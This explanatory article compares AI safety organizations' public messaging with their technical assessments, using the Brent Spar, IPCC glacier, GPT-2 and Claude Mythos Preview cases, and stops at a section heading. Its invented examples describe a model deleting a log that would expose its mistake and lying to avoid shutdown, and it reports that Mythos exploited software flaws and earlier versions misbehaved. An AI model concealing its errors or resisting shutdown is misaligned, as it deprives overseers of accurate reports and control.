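# Gaps between AI safety organizations' public messaging and their own technical assessments

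## What a gap between message and assessment is, and why one might arise

Some companies and nonprofits warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do serious harm, including causing human extinction. Many of them also test AI models, forecast progress and publish reports on how large the danger is. This work, including its numbers and caveats, makes up an organization's technical assessment. Its public messaging is what it tells people who don't read technical reports, through press releases, interviews, social media posts, advertisements, fundraising appeals and testimony to lawmakers. A gap is a difference between an organization's public messaging and its own technical assessment at the same point in time.

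An organization's public messaging may be more alarming than its own studies support, or more reassuring. The standard in both cases is calibration, which means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports. Things that a calibrated speaker calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

### The organizations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable models and also publish studies of their dangers, most regularly in system cards, the reports on a model's tests and risks that developers publish at its release. Outside evaluation groups such as METR test the companies' models. Research nonprofits work on theory, experiments or forecasts. One of the oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started in 2000 to speed up the development of advanced AI and turned to its risks in 2005. Campaign groups try to influence the public and lawmakers.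 In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety, which also does research, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

Much of the nonprofit money has come from a few wealthy donors. The main grantmaker, then called Open Philanthropy, had given $330 million to the field by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*. Open Philanthropy also granted $30 million to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue over whether that money bought influence over safety or merely helped OpenAI move faster. Safety organizations and AI companies also have close personal ties. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel,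 MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. Dario Amodei led the safety team at OpenAI before leaving to start Anthropic.

A gap is possible because one organization can be researcher, campaigner and vendor at once. It is harder to identify a gap in a campaign group that does no testing or forecasting. The closest it has to a technical assessment is the outside study it relies on, and it may have honest reasons to disagree with that study.

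### From finding to headline

In a hypothetical case, a company's researchers instruct a model to reach a goal at any cost, and in 3 runs out of 100 the model deletes a log file that would have exposed a mistake. The company includes both the instruction and the count in its technical report, but in its blog post it writes only that the model "sometimes deletes evidence of its mistakes". A newspaper then runs the headline "AI covers its tracks", and a senator repeats it at a hearing. The gap between the company's message and its assessment is the instruction missing from the blog post. The newspaper is responsible for dropping "sometimes", but the headline becomes part of the company's public messaging if the company shares the article with approval.

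Researchers have measured a chain like this in health science. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. When a paper had found only a correlation, a third of the releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. News stories overstated the cause 81% of the time when the release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. Most of the exaggeration was already in the text that the institution had approved. But some stories exaggerated when the release had not, so a newspaper's wording is not reliable evidence of what an organization said.

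*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), a replication using releases from 2014 and 2015, found nearly the same split for causal claims, 82% against 16%. It did not find the link for health advice. The researchers suspected that this was because of how they defined exaggeration. If a press officer reported a benefit of chocolate and added a sensible warning against overindulgence, the release counted as exaggerated because the paper contained no such warning. Some additions to a public text are appropriate because it has a different audience.

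These studies also offer a way to measure the gap. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) counted a statement as exaggerated if it was stronger than any matching statement in the original research paper, without judging whether that paper was right. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) instead studies a "claim-reality gap" between the benefits that machine learning researchers promise and what their methods deliver. Measuring that gap requires knowing how things turned out, which no one can yet know for a catastrophe that may or may not happen in ten years. Two texts from the same organization can be compared today.

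The drawback of this convenience is that an organization whose technical work is itself inflated will show no gap. Vague technical work also keeps a gap from showing, because no public statement can depart from an assessment that commits the company to nothing definite. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety disclosures of leading AI companies and judged the reported results often too vague to inform policy.

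### The usual forms

Overstatement tends to take one of a few forms. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Technical assessment | Public message |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped probability | "We put the chance of a major accident by 2035 at 5 to 10%." | "A major accident is on its way." |
| Future risk stated as present | "Later models may help novices grow a virus." | "AI is teaching novices to grow viruses." |
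| Capability stated as propensity | "Asked to write a scam email, the model wrote a convincing one." | "The model tries to scam people." |
| Extreme test condition left out | "With lying as the only way to avoid shutdown, the model lied in 40 of 100 runs." | "The model lied in 40% of our tests." |
| Worst case given as the expected case | "Between 1,000 and 90,000 jobs will go, most likely about 8,000." | "AI will destroy 90,000 jobs." |

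A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when nobody pushes it. A locksmith is capable of burgling a house, but that doesn't show that locksmiths tend to burgle houses. A capability can still be frightening because someone may ask the model to use it, but the warning is then about the person asking.

Each form of gap can also make the message more reassuring than the assessment. An organization can present the best case as the expected one, or leave out the condition that made a test easy to pass. That condition is usually whether the model's safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user will meet, and a test with them off shows what someone who gets around them could obtain. Bowen and colleagues found that companies rarely do both, and argue that either result alone can mislead. Quoted alone, the first makes the model look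 safer than it is, and the second makes it look more dangerous.

### The test

The same five questions apply to every case, whichever way the suspected gap runs:

1. Do the two texts come from the same organization, from about the same date, and do they concern the same claim?
2. What did the organization write in its technical assessment, with which numbers, conditions and caveats?
3. What exactly did it tell the public?
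4. Who widened the difference: the organization's own writers, a spokesperson, a reporter, a politician?
5. Did anyone correct it, and where?

There is a gap between a short public text and the full report if the short text would give readers a different idea of how likely the harm is, when it might come or under what conditions it appeared. Brevity alone does not create a gap, since a press release has to leave out most of a hundred-page report.

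A message and an assessment must address the same claim for a difference between them to count as a gap. Suppose a chief executive tells an interviewer that AI has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, while the company's latest risk report rates the danger from its current model as low. A person could hold both views without contradiction, because the first covers all future AI and the second covers a single product this year. The dates matter too, because an organization may have changed its view between the report and the interview. That change would leave the public misinformed only if the organization failed to update the older text.

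Sincere alarm can occur with or without a gap. If a researcher expects AI to kill everyone and says so on television, and their institute has published the same expectation, viewers have heard what the institute thinks, even if the prediction is wrong or puts them off. But sincerity does not excuse a gap, because a frightened spokesperson can leave out a probability as easily as a cynical one.

AI safety staff also disagree with one another more than staff in most fields do. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting split over how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. If an employee gives an estimate that differs from the employer's report and labels it as personal, the two simply disagree. A gap arises when the organization presents the most alarming or most reassuring estimate among its staff as the institution's finding.

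A gap is also different from a mistaken forecast. If an institute forecasts an event for 2027 in its technical work, gives the press the same date, and the event doesn't happen, its forecast was wrong but its message matched its assessment. The failed forecast may not even count against the institute, since someone who gives ten separate warnings of harm at 10% each should expect about nine to be false alarms, meaning that the harm doesn't happen.

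### Reasons to sound alarmed

Donations are the most obvious incentive. *Threat as a Motivator of Political Activism*, by Miller and Krosnick, reports a field experiment in which a lobbying group sent potential contributors different versions of a letter. The version that stressed the threat of unwelcome policy changes brought in more contributions. The experiment covered only one group's mailing, and we would have to examine AI nonprofits' appeals to know whether they follow the same pattern. Grants are a less direct incentive. A foundation that funds work on extreme risks has less reason to renew a grant if the grantee concludes that the risks are small, though a foundation that values accuracy might reward that conclusion.

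Press attention is a weaker incentive than most people assume. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analyzed thousands of randomized headline trials from the website Upworthy. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, or from the site's average of 1.39% to about 1.42%. Words expressing fear lowered the rate slightly. The researchers say fear may matter more for what people share than for what they read in private.

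Neither the 2014 British study nor its replication found that exaggerated press releases were significantly more likely to make the news, although Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which they were 1.5 times as likely to. In a randomized trial reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019), researchers proposed adding a plain statement of what the evidence could show to some of 312 press releases. Of the releases assigned to that treatment, 53% made the news, compared with 56% of the rest. The trial was a weak test, since many releases in every group were already cautious and press offices rejected 45 of the 111 proposed statements. Still, the refusals suggest that some offices expect caution to put them at a disadvantage, and the expected benefit of a stronger claim can influence what people write even if that benefit doesn't exist.

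Recruitment and lobbying can also give organizations reasons to overstate risks. Campos and Schiff report that publicity in 2023 brought many people into AI safety, and a young engineer has more reason to change careers for an emergency than for a modest probability of harm. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their sellers claim, notes that lawmakers tend to back regulation after several conspicuous failures. An advocate who wants a law before the disaster therefore has a motive to describe a future harm as a present one.

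The need for sales and investment can give companies a reason to emphasize danger, because customers who hear that a model is dangerously capable also hear that it is capable. Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around a technology. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) uses it for critics who exaggerate what a technology can do and thereby its dangers. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* gives the example of US Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that emotion recognition would let governments identify dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy, although the science behind such systems is poor. A ban based on Merkley's fear might cover protests but not job interviews, and it might reinforce the manufacturers' claim that the product works.

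The charge holds only where the capability is false or unproven. It fits emotion recognition well, but it fits general-purpose models less well in 2026 than when Vinsel wrote, because those models now do much of what their makers advertised. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, goes further and accuses AI companies of stressing future catastrophe to distract lawmakers from present harms such as discrimination. Others dispute this accusation, which rests more on motive and timing than on documents.

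### Reasons to sound moderate

The desire for respectability pushes messages in the opposite direction from the desire for press attention. Critics have called fears of extinction overblown and even pseudoscientific, so a researcher who wants a hearing from other scientists may describe a 20% risk as "a concern worth studying". Groups may also soften their messages to keep access, since officials can stop inviting a group that embarrasses them and companies decide which outsiders test their models before release. Campos and Schiff suggest that friendships and shared history with industry leaders may also make the field's core organizations less willing to fund work that would look too hostile to those leaders.

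Legal liability mainly affects companies. If a company calls its own product dangerous, a future plaintiff could quote the statement against it. Exaggerating what a product can do is also risky, since the US Federal Trade Commission has warned businesses against claiming that an AI product can do more than current technology allows. According to *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, the commission's authority does not extend to nonprofits, which leaves them freer than companies to overstate.

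Calm messaging is usually better for revenue, and most large companies outside the AI safety world say nothing publicly about AI risks. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 32% of the world's 100 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, with an estimated 62% among the largest 1,000. Those that acknowledge risks focus on operational ones such as discrimination. They have little reason to dwell on harms that would fall on the public rather than the company.

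None of these incentives is evidence that anyone exaggerated. Alarm attracts donors and calm reassures customers, so a critic who starts from motive can accuse an organization of distortion whatever it says. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a September 2024 essay, he did not mention extinction and named labor market disruption as the only specific downside. The change is consistent with a company having more revenue to protect, but equally with Altman's view having softened as the technology developed. Only OpenAI's technical assessments from the same periods could show whether either statement departed from what the company's own researchers had found.

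## Greenpeace's Brent Spar estimate and the Himalayan glacier date

Environmental campaigners were accused of exaggerating long before AI safety groups were, and two of their best-known errors happened long enough ago that we can see the consequences. In 1995 Greenpeace announced that a disused oil store held far more oil than it did. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The IPCC took the date from the conservation charity WWF, which had taken it from a magazine interview.

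### The oil in the Brent Spar

The Brent Spar was a 147-meter-tall floating steel tank in which Shell stored North Sea crude oil. A pipeline made it redundant, and Shell retired it in 1991. Greenpeace's *Brent Spar the sea is not a dustbin* gives an estimated cost of £41 million for dismantling it on land and £19 million for sinking it in 2,500 meters of water off north-west Scotland. Shell's consultants predicted that the sinking would smother organisms on the seabed nearby and do little other harm, and the British government approved the plan. On April 30, 1995, Greenpeace activists climbed aboard and stayed for more than three weeks.

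Greenpeace used Shell's published figures for most of the pollutants inside the Brent Spar but disputed the figure for oil. In Times Higher Education's *Water and troubled oil*, the deep-sea scientist Tony Rice wrote that, by Shell's account, the tanks held about 100 tonnes of sludge, mostly sand but with some 10 tonnes of tarry residue, and another 40 tonnes of oil and wax lined the walls.

The activists checked this by lowering containers down the vent pipes that led to the tanks. According to *Greenpeace's Brent Spar apology* (Schoon, 1995), they concluded from the samples that oil filled the top 60 feet of tanks 300 feet deep. They had forgotten to allow for the length of the pipes. Oil trapped in a pipe could coat a container even if the tank below held very little. The sampling was also limited, because sludge had blocked the vent pipes of two other tanks and the activists got nothing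 from them.

Shell later hired Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian certification body, to make the independent inventory that Greenpeace had complained was missing. DNV found between 74 and 103 tonnes of oil, according to The Independent's *'Glaring error' on Brent Spar toxic waste*. Greenpeace's estimate of 5,500 tonnes was at least 53 times too high, while Shell's estimate of 53 tonnes was too low by less than half. Shell had also estimated that the Spar held fewer than 20 grams of PCBs, which are persistent, toxic chemicals used in old electrical equipment. DNV thought there might be up to eight kilograms in the light fittings, or 400 times as much. That was proportionally a bigger error than Greenpeace's, though DNV had yet to confirm it and noted that the parts would be easy to remove.

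Greenpeace's estimate of the oil on the Brent Spar was wrong, but the gap between its message and its own assessment arose because Greenpeace UK left out a caveat when it reported the estimate. On June 18 Greenpeace's German office published the University of Exeter's laboratory analysis of the samples. According to *Brent-Spar-Kampagne* (2015), that office's day-by-day chronology, the results strengthened a suspicion that an unknown quantity of oil might still be on board. Greenpeace UK then accused Shell of having 5,500 tonnes there. In a letter of apology quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace* (1995), Peter Melchett, Greenpeace UK's executive director, wrote that Greenpeace had often stressed that the sampling was not definitive, but conceded that his June 19 letter to Shell UK's board had presented it as showing "a particular quantity of oil".

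### Whether the estimate won the campaign

Shell gave up its plan to sink the Spar on the evening of June 20. Greenpeace dates its accusation to June 18, and the historian Hacke (2023) dates it to June 16. Either way, most of the pressure on Shell came before the accusation. The youth wing of the Christian Democrats in North Rhine-Westphalia made the first German call for a boycott on May 24. By June 1, 74% of Germans polled for Greenpeace said they were willing to avoid Shell's filling stations. The stations' tenants were complaining of heavy losses by June 13, and on June 15 Chancellor Helmut Kohl raised the matter with the British prime minister at a summit in Canada. The 5,500-tonne claim may have hardened opinion in the last days, but it is hard to believe that Shell would have sunk the Spar without it.

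The campaign's main argument didn't depend on the oil either. For *Emotion, Science and Rationality* (1999), Huxham and Sumner interviewed eight leading figures in the dispute, including three who worked for or with Greenpeace. None thought the immediate damage from sinking this one installation was important. One of the Greenpeace interviewees expected some local damage but added that "that was never the point". Greenpeace mainly feared a precedent, which was reasonable because Shell wanted to keep sea disposal open as an option for up to 50 installations in British waters and the government had been about to relax its guidelines.

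This could suggest a second gap, because Greenpeace had told the public during the campaign that the Spar's contents were a substantial environmental threat. The evidence for this gap is weaker because the interviews took place after the event, when playing down the contents also made the mistake seem less important. They don't establish what Greenpeace's staff believed in June 1995. But the scientists who thought the sinking harmless were not relying on Shell's oil figure. Rice argued in August 1995, before the apology, that it would make little difference whether the Spar held 50 tonnes or 5,000.

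### The apology and its cost

Greenpeace discovered its error while corresponding with DNV and apologized to Shell on September 5, eleven weeks after the company's reversal and more than a month before DNV reported. Greenpeace UK's head of science explained the sampling fault to the press, while calling it a "minor mistake". The correction was prompt and open, but Greenpeace's later accounts have been less consistent. Its 2015 German chronology includes both the false claim and the apology, while *The sea is not a dustbin*, a 2016 retrospective, mentions only that activists took samples from the tanks.

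British broadcasters began to regret their coverage before Greenpeace admitted its error. At the Edinburgh television festival in August, speakers said that Greenpeace had "conned" the television companies, which had relied heavily on footage that Greenpeace supplied. Reuters Events mistakenly places this self-criticism after the error was revealed. Rose (1995), Greenpeace UK's program director, replied to the broadcasters in *Brent Spar hangover* on August 28, a week before the apology. Rose pointed out that the BBC and ITN had both declined early invitations to come aboard, and that the press had largely ignored Greenpeace's attempts to interest it in the science. The broadcasters had complained about depending on one side's pictures, but the admission about the oil made it seem that they had complained about being lied to. The energy minister, Tim Eggar, quickly repeated the word "conned"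 on BBC radio.

*Nature* had also attacked Greenpeace's grasp of science in June, before anyone knew about the sampling fault, so the 5,500-tonne estimate did not cause all of the damage to the group's reputation. But it did give critics a number to quote. Oil & Gas Journal's *Greenpeace and spar oil* mocked the group's "crackerjack researchers". The Independent's editorial *Better to blunder than to lie* was more sympathetic. It gave Greenpeace credit for admitting the error, but warned that its supporters were tired of manipulation by governments and business and would soon leave a group with the same failings. In February 1999 the BBC broadcast an interview in which John Gummer, a former environment minister, accused the campaigners of lying. The BBC apologized to Greenpeace that November.

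Sources disagree about the lasting effect on Greenpeace's reputation. Hacke writes that Greenpeace lost the faith of supporters and the media, particularly in Britain, and cites the political scientist Grant Jordan's judgment that it harmed its own image more than Shell's. Reuters Events instead describes a long-lasting rise in public trust in Greenpeace and other nonprofits on questions of principle. Both accounts could be true of different audiences, such as British editors and German drivers. Huxham and Sumner cite MORI polls conducted between 1993 and 1996, which found that the British public trusted scientists working for environmental groups more than those working for industry or government. The polls don't resolve the disagreement, because trust in Greenpeace could have fallen considerably and still been higher than trust in Shell.

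The campaign's effect on the law is clearer. At a ministerial meeting on June 9, before Greenpeace published its estimate, Germany and some of the Scandinavian countries called for a ban on sinking installations, but Britain, Norway and France blocked it. Three years later the governments that jointly protect the north-east Atlantic adopted one. OSPAR (1998) prohibits dumping disused installations or leaving them in place, with exceptions for concrete structures and for the footings of steel structures weighing more than 10,000 tonnes. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)153* (2024) describes the ban as coming in the wake of the Brent Spar. The ban is still in force, and the UK Government's *Derogation methodology under OSPAR Decision 98/3, and associated policy changes* (2025) proposes a stricter test for exceptions.

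Greenpeace therefore got what it wanted, and most of the harm to others came from the campaign rather than from the false number. Shell lost sales, and the tenants who ran its German stations lost income until the company promised to compensate them. People damaged about fifty of those stations, firebombing two and shooting at one. Greenpeace condemned the violence, and the shooting and three arson attacks in its chronology all happened before June 18. The estimate did harm Greenpeace itself, by giving critics a ready answer to its later claims about science.

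### How 2035 got into a scientific assessment

The glacier date passed from the press into a scientific assessment, the reverse of how most exaggerations spread. In 1999 the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain told *New Scientist* magazine that the glaciers of the central and eastern Himalayas could disappear by 2035. Hasnain chaired an international working group on Himalayan glaciers, which gave the remark authority, but he never published the date in a scientific journal and in 2010 called it speculative. WWF repeated the date in a 2005 report on glacier retreat in Nepal, India and China, which the IPCC's 2007 assessment then cited.

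Hasnain had said that the glaciers in part of the range could disappear, but the IPCC's chapter on Asia covered the Himalayan glaciers as a whole and called the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035, "perhaps sooner", very high. A careful reader should have noticed that the next sentence contradicted this, because it predicted that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometers by the same year. The Himalayan glaciers also cover only a small fraction of 500,000 square kilometers. The figures appear to come from a 1996 study by the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov, who was writing about all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and the year 2350.

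A table in the chapter also had an arithmetic error. The Pindari glacier retreated 2,840 meters between 1845 and 1966, or about 23 meters a year, but the table gave 135 meters a year, the result of dividing by 21 years instead of 121.

The chapter on snow and ice, written by the IPCC's own glacier specialists, gave no date for the end of the Himalayan glaciers. It reported that glaciers in Asia's high mountains had generally shrunk, at varying rates, and that several in the Karakoram range had advanced or thickened. This chapter was in the assessment's volume on physical science, while a separate team wrote the volume on the impacts of climate change, which included the chapter on Asia. Georg Kaser, an Austrian glaciologist who worked on the physical science volume, said in January 2010 that he had warned colleagues about the 2035 figure in 2006. In a letter to *Science* that month, Graham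 Cogley, Kaser and two other glaciologists calculated that, to disappear by 2035, the ice would have to melt 25 times as fast after 1999 as it had between 1960 and 1999.

Whether this counts as a gap depends on which texts one compares. The IPCC left the date out of its summaries for policymakers, so its most public documents did not go beyond its technical work, although two parts of that work contradicted each other. WWF is closer to the usual pattern, since it gave donors and journalists a research report whose most alarming date was based on a magazine quotation. The clearest gap was in a later statement by the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper in which the geologist Vijay Kumar Raina questioned the alarm over the glaciers. Pachauri dismissed it as "voodoo science", although the IPCC's own specialists had found no support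 for the date.

### The correction and the review

The IPCC corrected the claim on January 20, 2010, a few days after the British press traced it to the magazine. Its leaders wrote that the paragraph relied on poorly substantiated estimates and that the panel's standards of evidence had not been properly applied. They expressed regret but stood by the broader conclusion that shrinking glaciers and snow cover would reduce water supplies in regions fed by mountain ranges such as the Himalayas. WWF also withdrew the date.

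In March 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organization of the world's science academies, to review how the panel worked. The council reported in August that the assessment process had been successful overall. But it found that reviewers had questioned the glacier passage before publication and that the authors had not dealt with their comments. One reviewer had noticed a contradiction in the passage, which had the glaciers both vanishing and shrinking to 100,000 square kilometers. Japan's government had asked how certain the statement was. The council recommended giving more authority to the IPCC's review editors, whose job was to make sure that authors answered such comments. It also asked the panel to flag sources that had not been peer-reviewed.

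The council also found that the summary of the impacts volume expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence behind them or were too vague to be wrong. The IPCC already had a scale that tied words such as "very likely" to percentages, but the council wanted authors to give numerical probabilities only where the evidence was good enough. It also called the panel slow to respond to errors and asked for rules on who could speak for it, to keep the panel's leaders from drifting into advocacy.

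### What happened to trust

The glacier correction came two months after "Climategate". In November 2009 someone stole more than a thousand emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia in Britain and put them online. Critics read some of them as evidence that scientists had manipulated data. An inquiry led by Muir Russell later found no reason to doubt the researchers' rigor and honesty, but criticized their lack of openness.

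Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues at Yale and George Mason universities surveyed 2,164 American adults in the fall of 2008 and another 1,001 between late December 2009 and early January 2010. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. Trust in scientists as a source of information about it fell by about eight percentage points, to roughly three-quarters. In their 2013 paper on Climategate and the loss of trust, they reported that trust fell mainly among political conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values. About 29% of respondents had heard of the emails, and around half of those said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists.

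This survey provides almost no evidence about the effect of the glacier error, because the interviews ended more than two weeks before the IPCC's correction. It is nevertheless often cited as evidence that scandal damaged climate science in 2010. Its evidence on the effect of the emails is mixed. Trust in television weather reporters and the news media fell slightly more than trust in scientists, so something broader than Climategate probably contributed to the decline. Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that the recession explained the drop in Americans' belief in climate change better than the scandals did, since concern about the environment had also fallen in earlier downturns.

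Jon Krosnick of Stanford University asked about both events in a survey of 1,000 American adults in June 2010 and found no loss of trust. 71% trusted environmental scientists at least a moderate amount, compared with 70% in 2009 and 68% in 2008. Only 9% both knew of the emails and thought they showed that climate scientists were untrustworthy, and the figure for the reported flaws in the IPCC's work was 13%. Krosnick asked a different question from Leiserowitz and colleagues, and asked it five months later, so the two results are compatible if trust fell over the winter and recovered by summer.

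William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith found in 2014 that internet searches for skeptical terms, such as those calling global warming a hoax, rose sharply around the two events, but they found no sign of an effect lasting more than a few months. However, searches are a poor measure of belief, and the totals would barely change if a small group permanently stopped trusting scientists.

No survey can cleanly separate the effects of the two events. They happened two months apart, news stories often presented them together, and they coincided with a recession and a failed climate summit in Copenhagen. Krosnick's separate questions are the best attempt, but people are poor judges of why they distrust someone, and those who already distrusted climate scientists could cite either event as the reason. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by showing people one error at a time, but they are less realistic.

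The 2035 date is also harder to credit with any success than the Brent Spar campaign. Governments agreed in December 2010 to aim to keep warming below 2°C, but they were already moving toward that target before the correction. The broader warning about glacier loss was sound without the date. A 2019 assessment by the International Centre for Integrated Mountain Development in Nepal projected that the Hindu Kush and Himalayan region would lose about a third of its glacier ice by 2100 even if warming stopped at 1.5°C, and about two-thirds if emissions stayed high.

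The claim mostly hurt people who had not made it. Hasnain and WWF had to explain themselves for a few weeks, while the IPCC went through an international review and Pachauri faced calls to resign. Critics used one paragraph to discredit the whole assessment, which hundreds of scientists had worked on without pay, including the glacier specialists, whose own chapter had been right.

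## Models withheld as dangerous: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Outsiders could show that the Brent Spar and glacier figures were wrong once they had inspected the tanks or traced the source. When a company says a model is dangerous and keeps it private, outsiders cannot check the claim at first. OpenAI made such a claim in February 2019 about GPT-2, which wrote fairly convincing prose. Anthropic made one in April 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited flaws in software. Critics accused both companies of using claims of danger as advertising.

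### OpenAI's announcement and the headlines

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted as a model learns. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue almost any opening passage in a matching style. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and release a much smaller one. It listed misuses that it could "imagine", including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

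OpenAI also disclosed the model's weaknesses. GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Its researchers usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half the samples were reasonable. They had picked the published samples by hand and said so in a footnote.

The well-remembered phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's post. The Guardian ran a headline that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release, say creators", and Wired's headline called it too dangerous to make public, without the "may". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging OpenAI to publish the model, described a flurry of coverage in the same terms. Seven years later, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still presented the phrase as OpenAI's own declaration. Reporters therefore did most to widen the gap between the public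 message and OpenAI's own assessment, although OpenAI had discussed the decision with the press and could have guessed how withholding a model would affect the headlines.

### The staged release

In May OpenAI announced that it would publish GPT-2 in stages, to give people time to study each size before the next one came out.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
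| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

With the August release, OpenAI reported early findings on misuse. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University had shown people news articles written by GPT-2 and real ones from *The New York Times*. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. A person had chosen which GPT-2 articles to show, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, and unselected articles would have done worse.

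OpenAI's researchers also found machine-written text hard to detect. They thought a useful detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and existing methods reached only the low to mid 90s. The shortfall is serious because most text is human-written. Suppose 1 post in 100 on a website is machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of posts of either kind correctly. Among 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written.

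When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was reassuring about the smaller versions but less so about the largest, because the public had only had access to it since late August, through a copy that outsiders made.

### The charge of hype

Researchers who worked on language models had been mostly hostile in February. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarized their complaints that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to generate media hype. Many also felt that secrecy made the work harder to replicate and verify, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. People who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky.

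Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the methods behind such models, rejected the first complaint and was undecided about the second. Although GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, he argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that a problem can be solved. He also said that every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by the results.

Howard's answer to whether OpenAI should release GPT-2 was "Frankly, I don't know." Howard estimated that another organization would need about $100,000 and at least a couple of months to rebuild the model. The delay would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn a software maker about a flaw before publishing it. However, a foreign government seeking to disrupt an election could easily afford the $100,000, which many people who might build defenses could not.

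The prediction about copying was right. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version five times as large. None had yet published a full-size model. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a plan to release a copy in defiance of OpenAI but dropped it after talking to the company and other researchers. In late August two other researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy, so in practice the restriction lasted about six months.

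None of this shows a gap between OpenAI's public messaging and its technical assessments. OpenAI hedged its public claims about as much as its evidence required, and it published the later findings whether or not they supported its caution. It may still have wanted the attention, but the texts do not show whether it did.

Miles Brundage, a co-author of the February post, later objected to OpenAI's retelling of the episode. In a March 2025 statement on safety, the company said it had treated GPT-2 with caution disproportionate to the model's apparent power, and attributed this to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in a single leap. Brundage, who had left OpenAI in 2024, replied that the decision had never rested on that belief. He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned, the same approach it now presented as a newer philosophy. He also argued that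 the lack of harm did not prove the caution excessive, since OpenAI had to decide with the information it had in 2019.

### What Anthropic announced

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026) that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" and that all the major browsers and operating systems were affected. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations would use it to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

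Anthropic's researchers published the technical case on the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They put a program and its source code in an isolated computing environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code, run the program and test its guesses. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg.

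Mythos Preview differed most strikingly from Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, in writing exploits. Given flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In a test on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

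Anthropic also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The company reported incidents in which earlier versions of the model had misbehaved, along with the model's benchmark scores. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

### Where the announcement went further than the technical post

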